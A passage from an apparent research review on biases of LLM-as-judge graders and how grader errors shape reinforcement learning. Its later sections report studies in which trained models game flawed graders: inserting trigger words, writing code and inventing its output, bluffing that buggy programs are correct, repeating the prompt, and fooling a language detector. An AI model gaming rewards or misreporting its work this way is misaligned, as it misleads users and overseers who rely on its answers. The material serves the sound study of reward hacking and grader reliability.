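Soumik also compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a markup for headings, bold text and lists. On a scale where 0 means no preference and positive scores favor Markdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3-70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. Some preference for Markdown might be reasonable, because formatting can make an answer easier to read. But two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose Markdown only 57% of the time on average, while every grader except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

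In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) asked a question closer to one about facts. Three graders saw the same true answer with and without a bullet point and had to choose the more faithful version. The table shows the percentage of Turkish cases in which they chose the bulleted version.

| Grader | Answers of one or two words | Answers of 16 words or more |
|---|---|---|
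| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 | 81 |
| GLM-5.2 | 89 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2 | 0 |

Preferences differed between graders, and DeepSeek's reversed as the answers grew longer. But the two versions always appeared in the same order, so a preference for one position may account for part of the result. The graders also had to choose between two true answers. A grader with a slight preference for bullets would choose them every time in this test, but it might mark both versions correct if it saw them separately. Neither Ballı nor Soumik tested whether formatting makes a grader accept a false answer, so the evidence on formatting concerns only preference.

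### Cited sources

In early tests of citations, researchers added invented web addresses, quotations and book references to answers. In JudgeBiasBench, moving authoritative references from the better answer to the worse one changed 3% to 13% of verdicts by the general-purpose models from 2025 in the table above. In the largest experiment on factual claims, invented citations often made models reject true claims.

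Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims with no citation, a real citation or an invented one. The full set has 220,564 prompts, and four of the models answered a balanced sample of 15,000. The models responded to claims instead of grading another model's answers, but the task is close to grading without a reference. Invented citations raised every model's error rate on true claims, by 3 to 22 percentage points. GPT-5.4 mini's error rate rose from 17.6% to 37.3%.

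Invented citations reduced the errors of Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini on false claims, but increased those of two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini. Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate rose by 15.0 points on true claims and fell by 6.5 points on false ones, as if the citations had made it more likely to reject any claim. The journal's prestige made almost no difference.

Some of these rejections may be defensible. A sentence that begins "According to" and names an invented study contains a falsehood even if the rest is true. This format produced the most errors, or nearly the most, in most of the models, while naming only an author and year usually produced the fewest. Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points. But for general-knowledge claims, the real citations were to unrelated publications, so a careful reader might have distrusted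 those too.

### When a citation is fair evidence

A grader shouldn't ignore citations altogether, because a source can be good evidence. How much a citation should raise confidence depends on how much more often it accompanies true claims than false ones:

odds after = odds before × P(citation | true) / P(citation | false).

Suppose half of a model's claims are true, and it attaches a citation to 40% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. True claims are then twice as likely to have a citation, so a citation raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 67%. Now suppose the grader opens each cited page, and finds a real page that supports the claim for 60% of true claims and 3% of false ones. True claims are then 20 times as likely to have this support, so finding it raises the probability from 50% to 95%.

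*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) distinguishes whether a cited source exists from whether the cited passage supports the claim. Graders make mistakes on both questions. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a grader reviewed citations that an automatic checker had failed to confirm. In a sample of its verdicts, it was right about 43 of the 45 citations it called real, but only 48 of the 60 it called fabricated. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work by Qian and colleagues (2026) in which graders accepted claims that the cited passage did not support.

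A genuine document can also be weak evidence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested how four graders judged claims with and without news reports. Without a report, no grader accepted more than 1% of the claims, but Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after seeing a single unverified report. More copies of the same report moved graders from "unsure" to "true", although ten reprints of one wire story provide little more evidence than the first.

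A grader relies on a citation wrongly when it credits a source it hasn't checked, or lets the source outweigh evidence that already settles the claim. If the reference answer is 1963, the grader should mark 1958 wrong even if the response cites a journal. Crediting unchecked citations is especially risky in training, even if they track truth at the start. The model being trained can learn to attach a citation to every claim, so that citations no longer help distinguish true claims from false ones, while the grader continues to reward them. Rewarding length, layout or fluency carries the same risk, because the model can change all of them without learning any facts.

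### Fluency

One controlled experiment found that fluency had little effect on factual verdicts (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026, *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*). Eleven open-weight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters judged whether a table or figure supported claims from scientific papers. A language model reworded the claims, and each model judged every version ten times. Correcting the grammar or improving the fluency changed the share of "supported" verdicts by less than 3 percentage points, both for claims the evidence supported and for claims it refuted.

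Rewording claims to sound more convincing to reviewers made all eleven graders slightly less likely to accept supported claims, by 0.4 to 6.5 points. The drop may be partly justified, because human checkers judged that only 74.5% of the rewrites kept the original meaning. Cautious wording made graders more likely to accept claims, and this effect was larger and more consistent.

The graders in this study were given the evidence, and the original claims were already competent scientific prose. A grader that relies on memory might respond more to fluency, since Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found that graders favour familiar wording. The experiment did not test whether graders reject true claims written in broken sentences.

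### Language

The best controlled experiment on language is *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026). It used professional translations of MMLU in 14 languages besides English, with about 14,000 questions in each, and had seven graders choose between a right and a wrong answer. When both answers were in the same language, graders were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some did little better than guessing.

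Zhou, Luo and colleagues then put one answer in English and the other in another language. They measured the preference for English as

accuracy when the right answer is in English − accuracy when the right answer is in the other language.

A grader with no language preference would score 0, regardless of its knowledge of the subject. Most graders preferred English when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, some still preferred English, while M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained for multilingual grading, usually preferred the language of the question. Familiarity with the wording, measured by perplexity, explains only part of these preferences. When M-Prometheus compared English and Chinese answers, its choices correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, and it still preferred English when perplexity was equal.

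Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, found no general preference for English between equivalent answers. Four graders compared each of 419 good answers with its Chinese translation and called 82% to 98% of the comparisons ties. In the rest, they chose Chinese more often than English. A grader can recognize that two translations are equivalent without being able to verify either one, so it has less need to rely on language than when it must pick the right answer to a question it can't answer.

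In Yin's study, which measured how well answers followed instructions, translating the whole comparison into Chinese changed 11% to 14% of the verdicts. For GPT-4.1 Mini, 14.1% of verdicts switched between right and wrong and accuracy fell by 6.2 points, so about 10% became wrong and 4% became right. A review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), cites Fu and Liu (2025), who also found that graders' verdicts on the same content varied between languages, with chance-corrected agreement of about 0.3.

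Faulty test items can produce an apparent language bias. Ballı found that GLM-5.2 chose the true answer over a false one 64% of the time in Turkish and 96% of the time in English. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 to 500 items, which made the result more convincing. Ballı then read the items and discovered that a length limit had cut the Turkish answers to a few words. Most of the "false" answers were fragments of polite openings, and 12% were identical to the true answer. With the limit corrected, GLM-5.2 chose the true answer every time on a set of 80 items.

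Graders can misjudge answers in some languages more than in others, even when they have reference answers. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, compared M-Prometheus-14B with human reviewers on short factual answers. The grader accepted the same share as the reviewers when the prompt requested English or Korean, but 11.3 points fewer when it requested Chinese and 14.0 points fewer when it requested Hindi. Each language had only about 50 answers, and these differed between languages, so content may explain some of the gap. The scoring rule may explain more, because it counted unreadable and middling grades as rejections, and these were most common for Hindi.

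On multiple-choice questions, the same grader was too lenient and understated the difference in accuracy between English and Hindi. In a sample of answers, it accepted 66.0%, while reviewers accepted 37.9%. On the full set, its verdicts put accuracy 3.8 points higher in English than in Hindi, but comparing the chosen options with the answer key gave a gap of 19.8 points.

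## Expressed confidence, hedging and "I don't know"

A model that hedges or abstains when it is unsure of a fact can lose points because of a grader error or because of the scoring rule, which turns verdicts into points. Suppose a question asks for Hanna Lorenz's year of birth, and the reference answer is 1912. If a grader rejects "probably 1912", it has made an error, because the response gives the right year. If a benchmark gives "I don't know" the same score as "1921", the grader may have classified both responses correctly. The loss then comes from the scoring rule, and a more accurate grader would not change it.

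### What right-or-wrong scoring rewards

Under right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, including "I don't know". If a model gives its best guess a 10% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.1 for guessing and 0 for abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under such a rule, whatever the model believes about the answer. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model grader with a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair response with factual errors and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user, so "I don't know" could score lower than a false answer.

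Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer is right with probability c then expects

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. A penalty of 1 point corresponds to a target of 0.5, 3 points to 0.75 and 9 points to 0.9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 target, but its formula gives 3.) If the target is not stated, no single model can be best, because a bold model wins under a light penalty and a cautious one under a heavy penalty.

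On SimpleQA, the OpenAI benchmark whose grading prompt Lee's reference-swapping experiment used, the scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had a grader sort answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. GPT-4o attempted almost every question and got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and did not attempt the other 35.0%. Counting only correct answers puts GPT-4o ahead by 9.3 points. If the same verdicts are scored with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-4o gets −22.6 and Claude gets −7.2.

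SimpleQA's summary score favours guessing more than it appears to. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If C is the first share and A is the share of questions attempted, the score is 2C / (1 + A). As with F1@K, a guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. GPT-4o scores 38.4%, so a guess would raise its expected score if the chance of being right were above about 19%.

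### Hedges added to unchanged answers

The main early test of how graders treat hedges is EMBER, a benchmark from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). It has 2,000 answers to trivia questions, written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which people had labelled correct or incorrect. GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice without changing its content, once adding a phrase such as "I am confident" and once adding one such as "I'm not sure". The phrases came from the 20 confident and 20 uncertain expressions that models used most often, and people checked the rewrites. Five graders then compared each version with the reference answer.

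The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's answers that each grader accepted.

| Grader | Correct, plain | Correct, uncertain | Wrong, plain | Wrong, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 12.8 |

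Uncertain phrases made every grader less likely to accept both correct and wrong answers. Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the correct answers that contained a hedge. Confident phrases had much less effect, lowering acceptance of correct answers by 0.3 to 4.9 points. The paper describes GPT-4-turbo as an exception that preferred answers with added phrases, but its main results table swaps that grader's results for correct and wrong answers. In the breakdown by dataset, GPT-4-turbo follows the same pattern as the other graders.

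Unlike the language models, human annotators were about equally accurate on all three versions. Nine annotators, three for each version, graded 100 answers. They were 87.3% accurate on both the plain and confident versions and 87.0% accurate on the uncertain one.

But some of the graders' rejections may have been reasonable. The uncertain phrases include "seems unlikely" and "I don't know", which together make up about 11% of the source distribution. Adding "seems unlikely" to a true answer can turn it into a denial. Even if GPT-4o rejected every correct answer with one of these two phrases, that would explain only about 11 points of its 19-point drop. But another 10% of the phrases were "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a grader could read as a refusal.

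The EMBER paper reports that Llama-3-70B was a more robust grader when the prompt warned that uncertain phrases may be deceiving or asked for step-by-step reasoning. The paper's figures support this when the grader chose the better of two outputs, but not when it judged single answers that were correct. For those answers, uncertain phrases lowered acceptance by 3.0 points with the original prompt, 4.3 points with the warning and 13.6 points with step-by-step reasoning.

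### Tests on newer graders

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer graders on 500 pairs of answers to questions about common misconceptions. A model reworded the wrong answer to sound definite ("It is definitively established that...") and the right one to sound doubtful ("It is possible that..."). Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer in 99.0% of pairs, Gemma 4 26B in 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b in 92.4%. Invented citations misled the graders far more often. When they were added to wrong answers from the same question collection, accuracy was 78.8% for Claude, 71.2% for gpt-oss and 51.0% for Gemma.

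The study has no neutral version of the pairs, so some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to wording. Warning the grader about assertive phrasing roughly halved the errors of gpt-oss and Gemma, which suggests wording caused a good part of them.

A grader that does well on pairs may not do well on single answers. On EMBER's pairs, GPT-4o lost only 3.0 points when the correct output expressed doubt and the wrong one expressed confidence, yet its acceptance of correct single answers fell by 19.0 points. A grader choosing between two answers can discount a hedge and pick the true one, but a grader of single answers also has to decide whether a hedged response counts as an answer. Yin, Wu and colleagues did not test that decision.

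The direction of the effect also depends on the task. In the simulated job interviews of *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), hedged responses scored an average of 2.610 and confident ones 3.276, but confidence may be a legitimate criterion in an interview. In the experiment by Wu, Ho and colleagues on scientific claims, cautious wording made graders more likely to accept a claim. That is understandable when the task is to judge whether evidence supports the claim, since a weaker claim needs less support.

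A grader with no reference or evidence has some reason to treat a hedge as a sign of error. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. But a grader that rejected every hedged answer would reject many correct ones and still miss about three quarters of the errors. Once a reference answer settles the question, the hedge adds no useful evidence about whether a model's answer is true.

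### "Probably 1912" and other hard cases

The easiest case is a correct answer with a hedge, such as "Probably 1912" when the answer is 1912. SimpleQA's grading rules, which *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) quotes more fully, permit hedging and guessing if the response includes the whole reference answer and nothing false, so a grader that follows them should accept this answer.

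"1912 or 1913" is harder to grade because it is true but doesn't choose a year. Under SimpleQA's original definitions, a response is wrong if it contradicts the reference even tentatively, for example by naming the right footballer and adding that another one may have scored too. "Or 1913" could be read as contradicting 1912, which would make the response wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revised the prompt so that a list of several guesses counts as not attempted. FactForm, the grader that Feng and colleagues built, would give the response 0.25, a quarter of the score for a correct answer.

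Graders also give inconsistent verdicts on responses that fall between answering and abstaining. Haas and colleagues graded each response ten times with the original prompt and read the ones with the most disagreement. Hedges and soft refusals were among the patterns that recurred. One question asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, with 7 as the reference answer. The response said that the show gives no exact number but makes clear it was a very long time.

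The third case is a wrong answer with a strong caveat, such as "1921, but I could easily be mistaken". SimpleQA marks this incorrect, just as it would mark "1921" without the caveat. The grade is right about the year, but it doesn't reflect the caveat, which could stop a reader from relying on the answer.

A fair verdict would separately record which answer or answers the response gives, whether it commits to one, whether that one is true, and how much confidence it expresses. A scoring rule can then combine these. Under the squared error that underlies the Brier score, for instance, the wrong answer "1921" gets a penalty of 1 if stated without a hedge, but 0.09 if given a probability of 0.3. The correct answer "1912" with a stated probability of 0.7 also gets a penalty of 0.09. Verbal hedges such as "probably" are harder to score this way because they have no fixed numerical value.

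Some evaluations already separate part of this record. The grading prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells the grader to ignore linguistic cues, count even a random guess as an attempt, and put abstentions in a separate category. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) goes further by requiring models to put one final decision in a box. A program reads any expression of uncertainty from the box, and the grader judges only whether an answer is correct. In a manual check of 100 outputs, the program was right every time and the grader disagreed with people once. This works because the format excludes answers like "1912 or 1913, I think", so it doesn't help with ordinary prose.

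### When answering pays

Grader error changes how confident a model should be before it answers, even under a rule that gives abstention its own score. Suppose an accepted answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a rejected answer −1. With a perfect grader, this is Kalai's rule with a penalty of 1, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability c of being right is above 0.5.

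Now let f be the false rejection rate and g the false acceptance rate. A correct answer earns +1 with probability 1 − f and −1 with probability f, or 1 − 2f on average. A wrong answer earns 2g − 1 on average. The expected reward for answering is

c(1 − 2f) − (1 − c)(1 − 2g).

If f and g are both below one half, this is positive when

c > (1 − 2g) / ((1 − 2f) + (1 − 2g)).

| False rejection rate f | False acceptance rate g | Confidence needed to answer |
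|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.42 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.375 |

The second row uses the error rates that Feng and colleagues found for exact match. With these rates, a model should abstain even when it is 80% sure. Gaps in a list of reference answers have the same effect. In the third row, false acceptances make it worthwhile to give answers that are probably wrong. Equal error rates leave the threshold at 0.5 but reduce the gain from answering well. If the false rejection rate f is above one half and the false acceptance rate g is below it, abstaining always has a higher expected score than answering.

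The formula also applies when a grader treats hedged answers differently from plain ones. For plain answers, GPT-4o's rates in EMBER were f = 0.073 and g = 0.179, which give a threshold of 0.43. For the same answers with an uncertain phrase added, the rates were f = 0.263 and g = 0.114, which give a threshold of 0.62. At 70% confidence, the expected score is 0.41 for the plain answer and 0.10 for the hedged one. With these rates the plain answer scores higher at every level of confidence, so training would favour dropping the hedge even when the doubt is justified.

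### Abstention in TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the +1, 0, −1 reward. The model answered questions from CRAG, a benchmark that supplies web pages for each question. One comparison used a right-or-wrong reward, which gives −1 for abstaining as well as for a wrong answer. Another kept the three-level reward but replaced the model grader with a rule-based checker. The table gives percentages of the test questions, with unreported shares calculated from the published scores.

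| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, model grader | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Three-level reward, model grader | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| Three-level reward, rule-based checker | 0.0 | 3.6 | 96.4 |

The right-or-wrong reward nearly eliminated abstention, as Kalai's argument predicts. This happens because GRPO compares each response's reward with the mean of its group. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, every response earns −1, so none has an advantage and training doesn't encourage abstaining. Under the three-level reward, the abstentions in such a group score above the mean, so training reinforces them. But if the group also contains enough correct answers to raise the mean above 0, training discourages abstaining.

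Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, which gives a rough test of the break-even calculation. If abstaining earns a and the grader makes no errors, answering has the higher expected reward when c is above (1 + a)/2. For rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the confidence thresholds should therefore be 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The trained models' abstention rates rose in the predicted order, from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7% of questions.

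The run with the rule-based checker also went in the predicted direction, but further than a false rejection rate of 0.42 would suggest. At a threshold of 0.86, a model that could judge its own confidence would still answer the questions it was nearly certain of, but this one gave no correct answers. The researchers did not report the checker's error rates, and f may have been above one half. One reference answer in CRAG is a sentence explaining that the singer Lizzo has never won a certain Grammy, though she has been nominated twice, so a string comparison would reject the correct answer "0". The researchers attribute the model grader's advantage to its ability to recognize partly correct answers and finer errors. Their result shows how much damage a poor checker can do when the reward permits abstention, but it comes from a single comparison.

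### When training teaches a model to bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, offer another explanation for such a collapse. They studied rewards that pay a certain amount b for a response that nobody checks, and r for an attempt that a checker accepts. In their main coding example, a model may call a program correct, which earns b unchecked, or call it buggy and supply an input that makes it fail, which earns r if the input works. Calling a buggy program correct is a bluff. If the checker accepts a share p of attempts, an attempt earns pr on average, so their first prediction is that honest attempts survive training when

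p × r / b > 1.

The same scheme applies to abstention, where the safe response is "I don't know" and the danger is that the model stops answering. One test used a small Qwen model that answered 70% of grade-school mathematics problems correctly before training. With r = 1, abstaining should become the dominant response if its reward exceeds about 0.70.

The break-even formula above is a special case. GRPO compares rewards only within a group, so adding 1 to every reward has no effect, and rewards of +1, 0 and −1 are equivalent to 2, 1 and 0. Then r = 2 and b = 1, and answering earns more than abstaining on average when the checker accepts more than half of the attempts. Before training, 53% of the TruthRL model's attempts were correct, just above that threshold. A checker that rejected 42% of the correct attempts would have accepted only 31% of all attempts. If the model could not yet separate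 easy questions from hard ones, training would have pushed it towards abstaining on all of them. This would explain the collapse without a false rejection rate above one half. The account is rough because TruthRL's version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which moves the threshold, and Bottman and Oblomkov left that step out.

They ran training on both sides of the threshold in seven conditions, covering logic puzzles, code and the mathematics problems. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. Some runs slightly below 1 also avoided collapse, because the model's attempts improved during training and p rose before the unchecked response took over. To test this explanation, they replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, with probability equal to the model's starting success rate. This kept the expected reward the same at the start, but better attempts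 no longer increased it. At pr/b = 0.95 on the easier logic puzzles, all four runs with the checker recovered, and all four with the lottery collapsed.

Increasing the reward for attempts helps only up to a point. At pr/b = 3, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, so they had begun to report nonexistent bugs. It worked better to reward attempts generously until p rose and then cut the reward. On the harder logic puzzles, this kept the model at least 67% honest at a final ratio of 0.92, while models trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 4% and 15%. On the easier puzzles, the model learned to give the rewarded verdict instead of the true one, but a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations) could still recover the true verdict after honesty had collapsed.

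## How training turns grader errors into model behaviour

A grader that accepts plain answers more readily than hedged ones rewards a policy for dropping its hedges. If the grader instead errs at the same rates on every kind of answer, correct answers still earn more than wrong ones on average, so the errors mainly slow learning rather than push the policy in a particular direction.

### Constant error rates

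Let r be the reward that a perfect grader would give, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the real grader has a false rejection rate f and a false acceptance rate g, a correct answer earns 1 − f on average and a wrong one earns g. One formula covers both cases:

expected reward = g + (1 − f − g) × r.

Suppose a grader rejects a fraction f = 0.2 of correct answers and accepts a fraction g = 0.3 of wrong ones. If accepted answers get a reward of 1 and rejected answers get 0, correct answers average 0.8 and wrong ones average 0.3. GRPO compares answers only within a group, so the baseline reward of g that both averages include cancels out. The gap between correct and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 1 − f − g, but correct answers still get a higher average reward as long as f + g is below 1.

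The quantity 1 − f − g is Youden's J, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0, and one that accepts wrong answers more often has a negative J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, built a mathematical model of GRPO on a single question. In their model, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The share of wrong answers therefore falls towards 0 if J is positive and rises towards 1 if J is negative. They conclude that random errors change how fast the model learns but not the outcome it approaches.

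To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and flipped the true verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training.

| False acceptance rate g | False rejection rate f | J | Solved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4 |
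| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning in every row. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so we don't know whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up. They probably would not under the common KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting version, because the final share of wrong answers in Rad's model then depends on J. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) likewise finds that random errors lower the end point under fixed regularization, and it proposes a correction for known error rates.

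The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because of σ. At the start, the grader that rejects 70% of correct programs accepts about 4% of all programs, so σ is 0.19 and J/σ is 1.56. The grader that accepts 70% of wrong programs accepts 74% of all programs, so σ is 0.44 and J/σ is 0.68. These values assume large groups; with groups of eight, as in the experiment, the difference is smaller but in the same direction. Once most programs are correct, J/σ is higher for the grader that makes only false acceptances, so random false rejections aren't always the milder error.

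Tolerance for random errors also varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors in training. In one, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was 0.4. In another study, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The gain from random rewards did not carry over to other model families, and researchers still disagree about its cause. One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. An improvement in training is therefore weak evidence that the grader was accurate.

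### Error rates that depend on style

If f and g vary with how an answer is written, the formula no longer guarantees that the ranking of answers is preserved. Suppose a policy can answer in a confident or a qualified style, and the grader treats the two differently.

| | Confident | Qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are correct | 50% | 60% |
| Correct answers accepted | 95% | 80% |
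| Wrong answers accepted | 30% | 5% |
| Expected reward | 0.625 | 0.50 |

The confident style earns an average reward of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.625, and the qualified style earns 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.50, so training favours the less accurate style. If the policy starts by using each style half the time and ends up always using the confident one, its average reward rises from 0.56 to 0.625 while its accuracy falls from 55% to 50%.

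Youden's J does not reveal this problem. It is 0.65 for confident answers, 0.75 for qualified ones and 0.68 for an equal mixture, so Rad's rule predicts learning. Within each style, the grader rewards correct answers more than wrong ones. The harm comes from how it scores one style relative to the other, which a single J for all answers does not measure.

How fast a style spreads depends on how common it already is. Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to natural selection. In the simplest equation for natural selection, a style grows in proportion to its current share multiplied by how far its average reward exceeds the overall average. In the example, the confident style grows about 25 times faster when it makes up half of the answers than when it makes up 1%. A style that the policy never uses can't grow, however highly the grader would score it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*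 (2026) introduces a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues tested how errors of this kind affect policies by training models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program could check every answer exactly, so the researchers could plant an error in the reward and still track true accuracy. They chose a difficulty at which both models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, started at a true reward of roughly 0.2 and reached about 0.9 when trained with a perfect grader.

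Some planted errors were random. Others followed a rule, such as rejecting correct answers that used certain mathematical formatting, accepting any number within 10% of the right one, or accepting any answer that contained a chosen word. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct on 500 new questions after training.

| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
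| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use the formatting | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that lack the formatting | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts numbers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

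Egashira and colleagues call the outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and systematic false rejections delayed learning, although OLMo had not fully caught up in every case after 500 steps. A grader that accepted approximate numbers caused a plateau. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the answers within most groups earned the same reward and training had almost nothing to reinforce.

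"Certainly" and "python" had different effects because the models learned a different way of answering with each word. They opened with "Certainly" and then did mostly correct arithmetic, but with "python" they wrote code and invented its output, such as −33.05 for the sum above, which is 79.637. Early in training, an ordinary attempt was right only about a fifth of the time, while an answer containing "python" always earned the full reward. This grader never rejected a correct answer, so its J could not fall below 0, and Rad's rule would never have predicted a collapse.

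False rejections do less harm because, if they are the grader's only errors, every rewarded answer is correct. A policy can then raise its reward by being right more often or by avoiding whatever triggers the rejections. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo instead inserted repetitive English words that made the language-detection program misidentify the language. But if a grader rejects all answers in some subject, a policy can't avoid the rejections this way, and training provides no signal there.

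### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger to explain why some false acceptances cause a plateau and others cause a collapse. A trigger is a word or phrase that the grader wrongly rewards. Its conditional advantage is the average advantage of the answers that contain it, calculated with the true rewards instead of the grader's. Suppose two of four answers to a question are correct, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If a phrase appears in both correct answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33. If it appears only in the two wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −1.

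The researchers then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. Every phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Trigger | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
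| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

The two phrases with a negative conditional advantage had almost the same score, but only one of them spread. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt endlessly without giving an answer. "Let me verify" was less common, and it faded because training also rewarded correct answers, which tended not to contain it. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread even when they were uncommon, because training on correct answers also made them more frequent. The true reward stalled once the phrase alone guaranteed acceptance.

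### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

A lower false acceptance rate at the start of training can lead to a worse result. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number initially accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more damage, especially to OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it pushed the model towards consistently over- or underestimating.

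The effect of a grader error also depends on what the model already tends to write. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the error that ruined the other two models had no effect on it. But it collapsed under most of the rules that accepted near misses, probably because it could already produce nearly correct answers. When two errors were combined, so that the grader rejected English and accepted "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly" and was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed.

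The error did less damage when it was less consistent. When "python" triggered acceptance only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the models did not exploit the word. This is reason for some optimism about real graders, because their biases are rarely absolute. In one example from Gupta and Joshi's review, faulty program tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 800 steps.

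The main results held for OLMo3-32B and across three random seeds, but they come from one arithmetic task with errors that the researchers wrote by hand.

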